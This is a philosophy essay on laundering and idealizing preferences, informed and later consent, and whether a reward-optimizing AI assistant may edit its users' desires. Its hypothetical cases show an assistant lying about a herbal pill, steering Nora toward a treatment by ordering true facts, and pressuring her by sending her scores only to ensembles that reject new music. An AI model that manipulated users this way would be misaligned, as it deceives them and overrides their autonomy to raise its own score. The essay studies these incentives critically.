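Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, defends filtering preferences as an alternative to rights. If we know only how much utility an outcome contains, we can't tell a starving person's relief at being fed from the satisfaction of his sadism. Many people therefore conclude that we need rights to protect us from other people's sadistic or meddlesome preferences. Goodin thinks this conclusion is premature and that we should first see whether we can launder the "dirty" preferences. He thinks we hesitate to do so only because we usually treat a preference as a ranking of social states and never discuss what lies behind it.

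Such a ranking partly reflects people's preferences about their own preferences, and Goodin uses these as a ground for filtering. If Vera is ashamed of hating Tom and wishes she didn't, the council can ignore her hatred on her own authority, without imposing anyone else's idea of goodwill. This justification seems to me better than Harsanyi's where it applies, but it doesn't apply to a sadist who is proud of his sadism. It could also let the council ignore innocent pleasures that someone's upbringing has made her ashamed of, and Parfit's objection about pain counts against any general rule that unwanted desires don't matter.

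Gârbacea (2026) uses the term very differently. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, she argues that language models should adapt to individual users, but warns that such systems might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. She calls this "preference laundering" because the system's own objectives become part of what the user wants, so the system appears to be serving the user's wishes. Unlike Goodin's laundering, this resembles money laundering, since it hides where a preference came from. Harsanyi's filter doesn't check where preferences come from, so it may accept preferences laundered in Gârbacea's sense.

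### Three engineered desires

Imagine a company whose AI assistant gets a higher score the more its users' preferences are satisfied. The assistant gives three users new desires.

Omar wants a herbal pill every morning because the assistant has falsely told him that it prevents heart attacks. Pia has come to hate her neighbour and wants his business to fail. She has no false beliefs about him and enjoys the thought of his ruin. Quentin passionately wants a glass of tap water with his dinner. He knows how the assistant gave him this desire, and he doesn't mind.

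| Desire | Would it survive the facts and careful thought? | Is it antisocial? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's for the pill | No | No | No |
| Pia's for her neighbour's ruin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quentin's for tap water | Yes | No | Yes |

Quentin's desire counts in full, although the assistant chose it only because it is easy to satisfy. Harsanyi reasons that correct information is the same for everyone, so if two people's informed preferences differ, their attitudes must differ. He attributes such differences to innate drives, experiences and social influences. The assistant is one more influence on Quentin's attitudes, and correcting Quentin's beliefs doesn't undo it, so a filter like Harsanyi's would allow the desire.

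Harsanyi might reply that some engineered desires are spurious. Discussing Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass, he says that the more pointless a preference looks, the more likely it is to result from a psychological disturbance. This test might exclude desires like those Zinke's preference adjustment machine creates, such as a passion for an even number of fish in the Amazon. But wanting water with dinner is not strange, so the assistant can get around the test by choosing desires that look ordinary.

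A stricter test of pointlessness would conflict with preference autonomy. Harsanyi describes Peter, a gifted young man who chooses to become a historian rather than a mathematician. Harsanyi accepts that an observer may say Peter has misjudged his abilities or job prospects, but thinks it quite inappropriate to tell him that he has chosen wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable. If Harsanyi is right, we can hardly tell Quentin that his desire for tap water doesn't count because wine is more worth wanting.

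The filter helps here because the assistant no longer gains by selling people useless pills or turning them against their neighbours. But the assistant can still raise its score by producing more people like Quentin.

### Ignoring a preference and removing it

When the council leaves Vera's malice out of its sum, it doesn't gain permission to remove the malice from her mind, just as an election official who sets aside an invalid ballot gains no authority to change the voter's opinions.

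Exclusion also changes what an optimizer gains by editing Vera. If her malice counted and Tom opened his bakery, deleting the malice would raise the total by 12. Once the rule excludes it, deleting it adds nothing directly. But Vera might complain to the council every week. Tom and the officials would then be better off if she liked him, which would give the optimizer a reason to edit her.

Perhaps Vera is proud of her hatred and wants to keep it. This higher-order preference is about her own mind, so it isn't obviously external. But Harsanyi might assign it to the hostile part of her personality, which he excludes. If so, her objection to the edit doesn't count. Otherwise, it is added to the sum, where stronger preferences can outweigh it.

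The rule for counting therefore doesn't protect Vera, but other parts of Harsanyi's theory might. The most relevant is a footnote on paternalism in the later paper, where Harsanyi says that he has no obligation to buy an alcoholic another drink, but also no right to stop him drinking by force. In general, he thinks we may refuse to help people act against their own interests. He accepts coercion to prevent self-damaging behaviour only if the damage would be utterly intolerable, or if innocent bystanders would suffer seriously. This comes close to saying that we may ignore a preference but not remove it. However, Harsanyi is writing about force, and an editor might quietly remove the man's taste for alcohol without using force.

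Harsanyi's discussion of addiction offers more protection. He holds that an addict's own careful judgement settles whether he would be better off without his habit. If the addict decides he would be, he may use medication, hypnosis or behaviour therapy to get rid of it, and if he decides he would not, we have to accept that too. Harsanyi treats patients who need strong painkillers in the same way, and cites Freud, who refused them in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly. This is a version of the idealized safeguard, since a person's considered view of a desire determines whether losing it would be good for them. It doesn't help Vera, though, because the optimizer would edit her for Tom's benefit rather than her own.

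Rule utilitarianism can protect people in her position. Harsanyi thinks we should judge an act by whether it follows the moral rules that would maximize social utility if everybody knew their content. If a rule let officials delete antisocial preferences without asking, people would worry about which feelings officials might call antisocial, and would probably hide them. Editing people secretly wouldn't avoid this objection, because Harsanyi requires us to assume that everyone knows the rule. He also expects the best rules to establish rights that we may override for an immediate gain in utility only in very rare cases. A right not to have one's desires edited could well be among them.

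This is the best safeguard in his theory, but it works only if people keep fearing such edits. If officials may also remove the fear, the rule no longer has that drawback. Sen and Williams use "abstraction" for the assumption that people's preferences don't depend on how a utilitarian society is run, and they think it implausible. It is even less plausible when an optimizer can edit desires.

Like presentism, Harsanyi's later account of welfare counts only the preferences people have now, specifically their informed ones. This is a further obstacle to desire editing, because the assistant gets no credit in advance for satisfying Quentin's future desire for tap water. But after the edit that desire is a present one, so an assistant that tries to maximize tomorrow's score still has a reason to make the change tonight.

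### Who applies the filter

Someone has to decide what Ron would want if he knew more, or whether Vera is malicious. Harsanyi insists that nobody may substitute their own preferences or values for those of a competent adult. He thinks this would be a morally unacceptable imposition, and he can't imagine any argument that an observer's values are a better standard for a person's interests than that person's own.

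Harsanyi admits that an observer can only work out what someone else would prefer by using the best information the observer has, which may be wrong. Two observers with different information will therefore give different accounts of the same person's informed preferences. Ron, using his own information, will conclude that his informed preference is for medicine B, while his doctor will say it is for A. The disagreement is easy enough to handle if Ron can see another doctor. But if an optimizer knows far more than anyone else, nobody can check what it says people would want.

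Sen and Williams add that finding out people's true preferences takes institutions, which will themselves form and alter preferences. Harsanyi suggests two less ambitious methods, studying the person's actual preferences and considering what other knowledgeable people prefer. If most people familiar with a benefit value it highly, he thinks we can reasonably assume that someone uninterested in it would value it too if better informed, unless some special disability prevents him from enjoying it. This is sensible advice for a doctor or a music teacher, but an optimizer could edit the knowledgeable people first and then cite their preferences as evidence of what everyone else would want.

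## What people would want if they were fully informed

Harsanyi defines a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the facts and thought clearly, but he doesn't explain how anyone could take in all those facts, or how much doing so would change her. Other writers describe the better-informed person more precisely. Four of their accounts can lead to different verdicts on the same desire edit, and three of these already rely on people's preferences about their own preferences.

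Suppose Nora has an office job and spends her evenings composing string quartets, which no ensemble has agreed to play. She sleeps badly after each rejection and sometimes wishes she didn't care so much. She has sung in the local choir and found it dull. Her AI assistant, which is scored on how many of its users' wishes come true, offers her a treatment that would remove her ambition and leave her content with the choir. Nora refuses, but perhaps she would accept if she knew everything the assistant knows.

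### Four accounts of an informed choice

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt considers a desire rational, however odd it looks, if it would survive or arise from a procedure he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls to mind the relevant available information, as vividly as possible and at times when it could affect the desire. Nora would picture the rejection letters and the bad nights, but also the evening when she finally got a slow movement right. Brandt excludes every influence except the information, so no therapist may praise her, scold her, impress her with his authority or relax her first.

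Brandt's test can apply to both first-order and higher-order desires. Nora can apply it to her wish to compose and, separately, to her wish to go on wanting to compose. If both wishes survive, she has a rational objection to the treatment. If the facts end her wish to compose, she doesn't need the treatment, because the assistant could have just told her the facts.

Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) distinguishes what an informed person wants for herself from what she wants for her uninformed self. An informed Nora has no use for a handbook on getting quartets performed, since she already knows what is in it, but she may want the actual Nora to read one. Railton therefore identifies a person's good with what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want or pursue. This is a higher-order account, although the higher-order desire belongs to the informed version of the person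 and the lower-order desire to the actual one.

David Lewis uses second-order desires more directly in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Sobel points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that this requires accurate powers of imagination, but not knowledge of every truth. In Nora's case, we would imagine living each of her possible lives and ask which desires we would want to have. "We" are people who share the relevant dispositions, so the answer doesn't depend on Nora alone.

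Watson's complaint that a second-order desire is just another desire still applies even if people can fully imagine what each option would be like. Sobel mentions that the philosopher Michael Smith raises a similar objection to Humeans, who think people can't work out what to want by reason alone.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes an initial goal for a superintelligent AI, not a definition of anyone's good. The AI would work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's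 volition. The extrapolation removes the hatred from a model of Fred without changing Fred himself.

Higher-order wishes also limit the extrapolation, which should count only the desires that people would want it to count. Yudkowsky wants the AI to require much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent something. It should give less weight to wishes that are unpredictable, self-contradictory or "distant", meaning hard to explain to the person as she is now. If our remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecake.

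| Account | Whose attitude decides | Is it already higher-order? | When it supports Nora's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Nora's, after repeated vivid exposure to the facts | No, though she can also test her higher-order desires | If she would then want the treatment |
| Railton | Informed Nora's, on behalf of the actual Nora | Yes | If informed Nora would want her to want only the choir |
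| Lewis | Ours, under full imaginative acquaintance | Yes | If we would desire to have the singer's desires and not the composer's |
| Yudkowsky | Humanity's extrapolated wishes, where they agree | Yes | If the agreement is strong and not too distant |

### An advisor who prefers a simpler Nora

Railton's account probably gives the assistant its best argument for the treatment. Informed Nora knows that her quartets are mediocre and that nobody will ever play them. She also knows how well the actual Nora would sleep after the treatment. She might conclude that the actual Nora would be happier with simpler desires, and want her to have them. On Railton's definition, having those desires would then be good for the actual Nora, whatever she thinks now.

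But information alone doesn't lead to this advice. If Nora cares more about composing than about contentment, she may still do so once she knows the facts, and want her actual self to persevere. An advisor who recommends the treatment must either have cared most about contentment all along or have changed what she cares about while learning the facts. In the first case, the treatment looks like a sensible means to Nora's own end, much like Hansel's conditioning. In the second, it is hard to see why the actual Nora should take advice from someone who no longer shares her priorities.

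Railton wanted to avoid this kind of alienation, and Sobel defends him with a case like Heathwood's unfamiliar cuisine. If someone would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, he needn't feel that a friend who recommends it is imposing an alien good. This seems right, because the ice cream suits tastes he already has. But Nora has already tried the choir, and it would suit her only after the treatment had changed her tastes.

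What the advisor wants Nora to want is also different from what the advisor wants someone to do to her. Informed Nora might hope that her actual self will grow out of composing, and still be appalled if an assistant removed the ambition overnight. A safeguard should therefore ask her about this particular edit, made by this editor and by this method. The assistant can answer that an advisor who cares only about results will accept the quickest method. That is true, but Railton's definition doesn't require informed Nora to care only about results.

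A related worry is that an advisor with far greater powers than Nora's might see her whole life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and think it not worth continuing. We would hardly let anyone act on that opinion, which suggests that even a perfectly informed judgement about what is good for someone doesn't give others permission to act on it.

### Can one person know what every life is like?

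The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick wanted desires to rest on a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". In the 1990s several philosophers argued that nobody could have one. Sobel gave the example of a first kiss in a 1994 article. To know what each possible first kiss would be like, the idealized person would have to experience many of them, but after a few she could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anybody.

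Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), stresses that what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. A trait that lets us appreciate one life can keep us from appreciating another. If Nora's peace in the choir would depend on never having known what it is like to write a good slow movement, an advisor who remembers writing one can't know how that peace feels.

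One repair is to give the advisor amnesia. She lives as a composer, forgets it, lives as a singer, and gets all her memories back at the end, so neither experience is spoiled by memories of the other. But she must have some particular character when she compares them afterwards, and a restless advisor will remember the singer's evenings differently from a placid one. We could also settle for less than full information, since Nora is choosing between only two lives, and people make tolerable choices of this sort by talking to others who have lived both ways. Sobel helped to make the objection, but he still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available.

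I think settling for less than full information is reasonable when Nora asks friends for advice, but riskier when the assistant decides which approximation is good enough.

Informing someone fully about a desire edit may also change what she wants, a difficulty that doesn't arise with ice cream. A perfect forecast of Nora's life after the treatment has to include what it is like to want only the choir. If the assistant represents this vividly enough, she may begin to want it, and part of the edit will have happened before she gives her opinion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Before reading it, he might reasonably regard it as brainwashing, even though he would later think it had shown him a better way to live. Yet being fully informed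 seems to require him to read it.

### Steering with true facts

In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), David Velleman objects that the same fact can be represented in many ways, which can move a person differently. The assistant can accurately tell Nora about her bad nights with a statistic, a diary entry or a film of her pacing the kitchen. Brandt asks for the ideally vivid representation, but each of these makes different things vivid, and the facts don't determine which one Nora should see.

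A defender of Brandt might reply that she should see them all. She would then have to see them in some order. To see how much this can matter, suppose that Nora's wish to keep her ambition has a strength of 10 and her wish for peace has a strength of 9 throughout. She accepts the treatment if the wish for peace is stronger at the end. The assistant has two true things to show her:

- an account of her bad nights, which halves whatever attachment to composing she feels at that moment;
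- a recording of the evening when the slow movement came right, which adds 6 to her attachment.

Nora learns the same two truths in either case, but the order changes her decision. If she learns about the bad nights first, her attachment goes from 10 to 5, then to 11 when she hears the recording, so she refuses. If she hears the recording first, it goes from 10 to 16, then to 8 when she learns about the bad nights, so she accepts.

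Repetition, which Brandt requires, does not remove this effect of order. If the assistant keeps repeating the pair with the bad nights first, her attachment after each round is 11, 11.5, 11.75 and so on towards 12. With the recording first, it is 8, 7, 6.5 and so on towards 6. Repetition removes only the influence of her original attitude. If Nora had begun with an attachment of 100, she would also end up close to 12 or 6, depending on the order.

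A stricter rule would allow the treatment only if Nora accepts it in every order. The treatment fails that rule with these two presentations. But the assistant can split the account of the bad nights into two parts, one about past nights and one about future nights, and each may halve her attachment. Because both parts have the same effect, only the position of the recording affects the result.

| Order of presentation | Nora's attachment at each stage | Does she accept? |
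|---|---|---|
| Nights, nights, recording | 10, 5, 2.5, 8.5 | Yes |
| Nights, recording, nights | 10, 5, 11, 5.5 | Yes |
| Recording, nights, nights | 10, 16, 8, 4 | Yes |

The treatment now passes the stricter rule, and the assistant still hasn't lied to her.

These numbers show only what can happen. Where the facts are simple, as with Ron and his medicines, people can consider them all at once, so the order in which they learn them hardly matters. A defender of idealization can also object that an ideally rational person wouldn't react as Nora does, because she would weigh everything at once. But Sobel and Rosati doubt that such an advisor exists. If some experiences change the person who has them, she can't have them all at once, so somebody has to decide which comes first.

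### Whether there is a right way to inform someone

We need a standard to call one of these presentations the correct one. David Enoch argues in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that theorists who base a person's good on her attitudes can't supply it. As Sobel recounts the argument, Enoch compares idealizing a person's desires to repairing a watch, which makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be nothing to repair. Likewise, it makes sense to improve Nora's desires if they are evidence of what is good for her anyway, but not if they determine it.

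Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealized desires match our judgements about what is good for people, but he thinks a theory needs more in its favour than giving the right answers. He considers the reply that people trust their desires more when they are better informed. He answers that they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent facts about value. He concedes that his argument doesn't refute a theorist who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that several prominent idealizers were doing this.

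Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what the option would be like, and that this isn't a fact about value. Someone carefully testing which ice cream a person likes best makes sure that she is equally hungry for each flavour, has her cleanse her palate in between, and varies the order in case her toothpaste affects the first one. These precautions don't assume that one flavour is really the best for her. If she wants an option only because she has the wrong idea of it, her desire is in a sense for the option as she falsely imagines it.

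Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. I find Sobel's reply convincing as far as it goes, and it usefully limits what an editor may do in the name of idealization. It gives us a reason to correct Nora's picture of the choir, but not to calm her down or make her more sensible unless that would make the picture more accurate. Yudkowsky's extrapolation, which also makes people more like those they wish they were, needs some further justification. Dorsey thinks critics and defenders of idealization both go wrong by overlooking how different its roles can be, and the difference between informing Nora and improving her seems a good example.

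However, the reply doesn't exclude engineered desires such as Quentin's, since he knows exactly what tap water is like. The ice-cream test also doesn't show how to inform Nora about two whole lives. A glass of water cleanses the palate, but nothing comparable would return her to how she was before she first heard the recording.

### Too many idealized selves

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It urges him to create a world of light bouncing between intricate machines instead of one of happy puppies, and admits that it can't explain why to anyone with a human brain. It may have seen something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about. If his idealized attitudes are supposed to determine what is valuable for him, he can't check this version's attitudes against an independent truth. He also can't just accept what it recommends,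 because different idealization procedures would have produced different advisors.

We could try to choose the idealization procedure without consulting the person's attitudes, for example by requiring full information. Carlsmith doubts that this is enough to single out one idealized self, because facts alone don't settle what to want for its own sake. If we choose the procedure based on the person's actual attitudes, those may conflict or be mistaken, and it is unclear why her views about procedure should outrank everything else she cares about. If we ask which procedure her idealized self would choose, we first have to say how to idealize her. Many procedures would produce a self who approves of the procedure used. For example, an editor could brainwash someone into thinking that the brainwashing had helped her see the truth.

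One answer is to rely on whatever the different selves agree about. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his possible selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can safely conclude that he shouldn't. This supports a safeguard that vetoes edits nearly every version of a person would reject. Such a veto would block the more extreme edits made by Zinke's preference adjustment machine, but it wouldn't settle Nora's case, since some plausible versions of her would choose the quartets and others the choir.

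Carlsmith concludes that we should treat hypothetical selves as advisors rather than authorities, and that each of us has to decide how far to trust them. The philosopher Horne considers a democratic solution and one modelled on trusteeship, and similarly concludes that the actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self has rational authority over it.

This is an attractive view of how a person should deliberate, but it is disappointing as protection against an optimizer because it returns the decision to the actual Nora's opinions about what sort of person to become. We turned to idealization partly because those opinions might be mistaken or might have been put there by an editor. The assistant would only have to make her admire placid people, and she would then choose for herself the advisor who recommends the choir.

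### Learning something and becoming someone else

In Regan's example, Jones learns that his friend has left Chicago, and his old aim explains why his new preference is better. Nora's change from composer to singer is different because her old aims don't support her new ones.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the assumption that an AI system should simply match its user's preferences, and observes that preferences change through learning, reflection and the transformation of values. It recommends that AI systems follow informed preferences where possible, meaning those a person has after reflection. This works well for learning, since Jones's informed preference is the one he would thank us for acting on. But it doesn't work for a genuine change of values, because the composer and the singer can each be fully informed and still disagree.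 An instruction to follow "her" informed preferences then doesn't settle what the assistant should do.

Extrapolation over long periods has the same problem. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief of his tribe with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large enough random pattern in a mathematical game could die out. A series of lessons could conceivably turn the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, but it would be odd to say that he had wanted to know about the patterns all along.

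One reply is that education often transforms values too, and a student who learns to love mathematics isn't the victim of an edit. I agree, but then the education must have been good because of something other than her younger self's informed preferences, such as how her teachers treated her or the worth of mathematics.

Later in his 1979 book, Brandt also argued that maximizing the satisfaction of desires isn't an intelligible aim when desires change over a lifetime, and he preferred to maximize happiness. An optimizer that maximized happiness would have even less reason to leave Nora's ambition unchanged.

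Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, and that a general assistant follow the ideal of a good assistant. This could well rule out Nora's treatment, because most of us think a good assistant doesn't try to make its employer easier to please. But the standard would come from an agreement among everyone with a stake in how such systems behave, rather than from Nora's idealized preferences, so adopting it means giving up on protecting her through her preferences alone.

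### What the optimizer must not control

Any idealization of Nora has to start from some version of her, and it should be one that the assistant hasn't yet altered. Lewis's theory raises the same issue for everyone. He considers the possibility that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. If "we" means people with the dispositions we actually have, it doesn't follow that these things would then have been good. Lewis thought that fixing the meaning of "we" in this way made the worry harder to state but didn't remove it. The fix is more useful against an editor, because altering people's dispositions tomorrow can't change a standard that refers to the ones they have today. But it also keeps the standard from changing, as a recorded veto does. Yudkowsky asks what people in 1800 would have thought of the year 2000, and expects that even many who wanted to abolish slavery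 would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

The assistant must also have no say in which facts Nora sees, how she sees them or in what order. Sobel notes that researchers can run a taste test double-blind, so that not even its designer is aiming for a particular answer. Someone could do the same for Nora by settling the rules of presentation before anyone knows which edit they will apply to. This precaution is worthless if the assistant may try several sets of rules and keep the one it likes. Yudkowsky would let the programmers of his AI make perhaps three attempts at a starting procedure, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). That may be tolerable when the output is a plan for a civilization, but a yes or no about Nora's treatment is only one bit. The assistant could decide the answer just by choosing between two procedures that give opposite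 results.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the programmers' choices may greatly affect where the extrapolation ends up. He considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the outcome and either let the AI proceed or switch it off. The judge could stop a disaster but would be less useful against a subtly steered result, because nobody would be alarmed to see Nora singing happily in her choir.

It would be safer still if the assistant gained nothing from the answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain why this is hard to arrange. Suppose a system's score at each moment depends on the state of the world and on a context, such as its user's current instructions, and the system maximizes its total score over time. It then has an incentive to bring about contexts in which points are easy to earn. If the assistant earns 2 points a day by helping Nora as a composer and 9 by helping her as a singer,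 then over 1,000 days it would earn 2,000 points if she were a composer and 9,000 if she were a singer. Basing the score on Nora's informed preferences doesn't remove this incentive, because she would be informed as a singer too.

They suggest building systems that rank outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but treat outcomes from different sequences as incomparable. The assistant would try to help Nora as well as it could whether she was a composer or a singer, but it would have no reliable tendency to turn her from one into the other. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale. If it worked, the idealizing procedure would need much less protection, because the assistant would have no incentive to tamper with it.

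Finally, the actual Nora should hear the informed Nora's reasons and be able to reject them. Yudkowsky accepts this rule between people. He thinks a helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate someone's wishes beyond what she would readily agree to, and should accept her answer if she hears the argument and still disagrees. His reasons are that people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives to help them. He thinks a superintelligent AI calls for different precautions. Such an AI might extrapolate far better than any friend, but an assistant that scores 9 points a day for a singer and 2 for a composer has a stronger incentive to interfere than most friends do.

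## Consent to having one's desires changed

The consent version of the safeguard says that nobody may edit a person's desires unless she has agreed. A friend who thinks Nora would be happier with the choir, but accepts her refusal of the treatment, is going by her lack of consent and not by her preferences. Medicine already has a similar rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a patient, though not an expert, can veto some treatments even when many expert physicians disagree with her. Watson's complaint that a second-order desire is only one more desire doesn't apply to consent, because giving permission isn't a way of desiring something.

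### Wanting without permitting, and permitting without wanting

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, gives two examples to show that a person can consent to something without desiring it, or desire it without consenting. In the first, a man would most like to insist on his favourite restaurant and get his way, but he gives in because he would rather do that than insist and end up eating alone. He has consented to his friend's restaurant while still preferring his own. In the second, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad that the bag was thrown and still demand compensation, because he never agreed to it.

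Nora might likewise be relieved if her ambition faded but refuse to let anyone remove it. An assistant that read her preferences perfectly and acted on them would treat her anyway, but a consent rule forbids this. Or she might agree to the treatment only for her husband's sake. The same assistant would then leave her alone, whereas a consent rule allows the treatment, though an assistant following that rule may still have good reasons not to act on reluctant consent.

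Chwang thinks consent gets its moral force from the attitude of not minding, in the sense that a person gives up her right to complain or demand compensation. He adds that having no attitude is different from not minding, so Nora's silence isn't consent. He leaves open whether she also has to express the attitude. A safeguard should require her to express it, because otherwise the assistant could claim to have detected that she doesn't mind, and nobody else could check.

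### What makes a yes count

Consent normally counts only if the person can understand and weigh the decision, has the relevant information, and agrees voluntarily. It also covers only what she agreed to. These conditions were not designed for edits to desires, and each is harder to apply to them.

Nora may lack capacity for a decision like this at three in the morning after a rejection letter, although she has it at breakfast. Waiting until breakfast solves that problem, but her right to withdraw consent would still be useless. Patients can usually withdraw their consent, so someone who dislikes a drug can stop taking it. After the treatment, Nora could still ask for her ambition back, but she would no longer want it.

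That is a reason to ask for more before the edit. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin suggests that rational people would want a kind of insurance against far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible decisions. He thinks they might accept an enforced waiting period before suicide, like the one some couples go through before a divorce. A waiting period before a desire edit has the same justification, and would do Nora very little harm if she still wanted the treatment a month later.

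Consent given under threat isn't voluntary, but the assistant can also pressure Nora without threatening her. If it sends her scores only to ensembles that never play new music, she will keep getting rejected, and the treatment will look better each time. A bad alternative doesn't by itself make consent involuntary, since a patient who must choose between surgery and death can validly consent to surgery. The problem here is that the assistant has made Nora's alternative worse to get her agreement.

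The scope of an edit is hard to state because desires depend on one another. Nora might agree to lose her ambition to compose and find that she no longer enjoys listening to quartets either. Her consent might also be too broad, for example if she once accepted a clause allowing the assistant to "improve her satisfaction". Dworkin faces a similar problem when he discusses consent to a government that may sometimes restrict people for their own good. He compares this consent to a more or less blank cheque and says that it needs carefully defined limits. He also cites Mill's example that a contract for perpetual servitude is not valid. Consent to all future edits would resemble such a contract, except that the edits could also prevent the person from coming to resent it.

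### Agreeing to something one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul has raised a deeper problem about information. Friedman (2015) quotes her definitions in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having that kind of experience. It is personally transformative if it changes her enough to revise her core preferences substantially, or to revise how she experiences being herself. Paul's main example is becoming a parent, which she thinks does both. If Nora can't learn from a leaflet, or in any other way beforehand, what it would be like to want only the choir, she can't judge how good that life would be for her.

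Not every edit raises this problem. A man who is afraid of spiders knows roughly what it is like to see one calmly, because he sees beetles calmly every day. Paul's argument therefore casts doubt on Nora's consent and on anyone's consent to Arneson's pill, but not on this man's consent to therapy.

Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, some argue that looking after a much younger sibling gives at least some evidence about what parenthood is like. Others say that a person can choose well without knowing what an experience is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe, and this seems to be enough reason to look. Richard Pettigrew similarly proposes that people can gather evidence about how others value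 an experience and how it changes what those people want, then weigh the possible changes by their probability.

Paul answers that people who rely on testimony aren't choosing on the basis of what their own future will be like for them, which is how they want to make such personal decisions. A simpler difficulty is that desire edits change the standards people use to judge the result. Looking into the box presumably doesn't change anyone's standards, so reports from people who have looked are good evidence. But everyone who takes Arneson's pill would report being pleased, so Nora could learn only that the treatment works, even if she interviewed a thousand former composers.

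*Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine* (2023) argues that informed consent is inadequate for decisions of this kind, which patients often must make with clinicians who have more power and expertise. But ordinary consent has never required people to know what a treatment's results will feel like. People validly consent to amputations without knowing what it is like to live without a leg. They may also know enough about the alternative to make a rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Rachel McKinnon, who argues that someone with severe depression can rationally choose gender transition without knowing what it will be like, because continuing as before would be so bad.

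Whether Paul's problem undermines consent therefore depends on what we use consent for. If Nora understands that she can't foresee her new life and still says yes, she has given permission, and nobody wrongs her by acting on it. But her consent is poor evidence that the treatment will be good for her, so an assistant that treats it as proof of benefit is making a mistake.

### Permission that arrives afterwards

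If people can judge a new life only by living it, perhaps we should ask them once they are living it. Dworkin proposed something like this for children, which he called "future-oriented consent". He described parents who restrict a child as wagering that the child will later see that the restrictions were wise.

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed the idea into a general account of when we may coerce people for their own good. She based it on actual consent, which people can give before or after the interference. She also counted a disposition to consent if asked or if given relevant information. Her critics found consent given after the interference mysterious, since permission normally concerns what is going to happen. Chwang replies that a person can decide not to press charges after the event as easily as before it. It is also not strange for a present power to depend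 on the future, as when a bank lends money today because the borrower will repay it.

A second complaint is that later consent may never come. Suppose an official drags a man back from an unsafe bridge, expecting him to approve, and lightning kills the man before he can. Chwang answers that a surgeon who relies on prior consent can be just as unlucky if someone has forged the patient's signature. If we judge the official and the surgeon by what they reasonably expected, neither has done wrong. If we judge them by the facts, bad luck can undermine either kind of consent.

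The bridge is a good case for later consent because the official changes where the man is without changing his judgement. A desire edit changes the judgement that the person will use to assess the edit. The table compares the bridge with Hansel's conditioning and Arneson's pill.

| | Would he agree beforehand? | Will he approve afterwards? | Would he have agreed if informed and thinking clearly? |
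|---|---|---|---|
| Man on the unsafe bridge | There is no time to ask | Probably | Yes, unless he wants to die |
| Hansel, conditioned to want to work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arneson, given the pill | No | Yes | No, if he would still care about Sam |

Only the middle column fails to separate the pill from the other two cases. Chwang considers this objection through the example of a scientist who brainwashes bystanders into approving of what he does to them. Chwang treats the victim as someone who has changed her mind. He argues that people also change their minds before an intervention, so everyone needs an account of which opinion counts most, and any adequate account will prefer the opinion she held before the brainwashing. But this doesn't cover children, who had no earlier opinion. For them, Chwang says that some ways of causing approval are legitimate, but brainwashing isn't because it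 bypasses the person's reasoning. He admits that he leaves this distinction vague. Historical conditions on endorsement are meant to draw the same distinction, so later consent can't replace them.

Even when we can't tell whether an editor bypassed someone's reasoning, we can ask how strongly the person's later approval supports the edit. Suppose 98% of people approve after a good edit and 95% approve after a bad one. Approval is then only 1.03 times as likely after a good edit, so it is very weak evidence that the edit was good. Disapproval is 2.5 times as likely after a bad edit, so complaints deserve more weight than approval.

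However, complaints don't always show that the interference was wrong. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a man who condemns the official for pulling him off the bridge. If nobody knew he would object, the first interference was still justified, but his objection makes any further interference wrong. This rule is sensible in the bridge case, but someone who edits desires can avoid it, because a person whose desires have been successfully edited won't object to the next edit.

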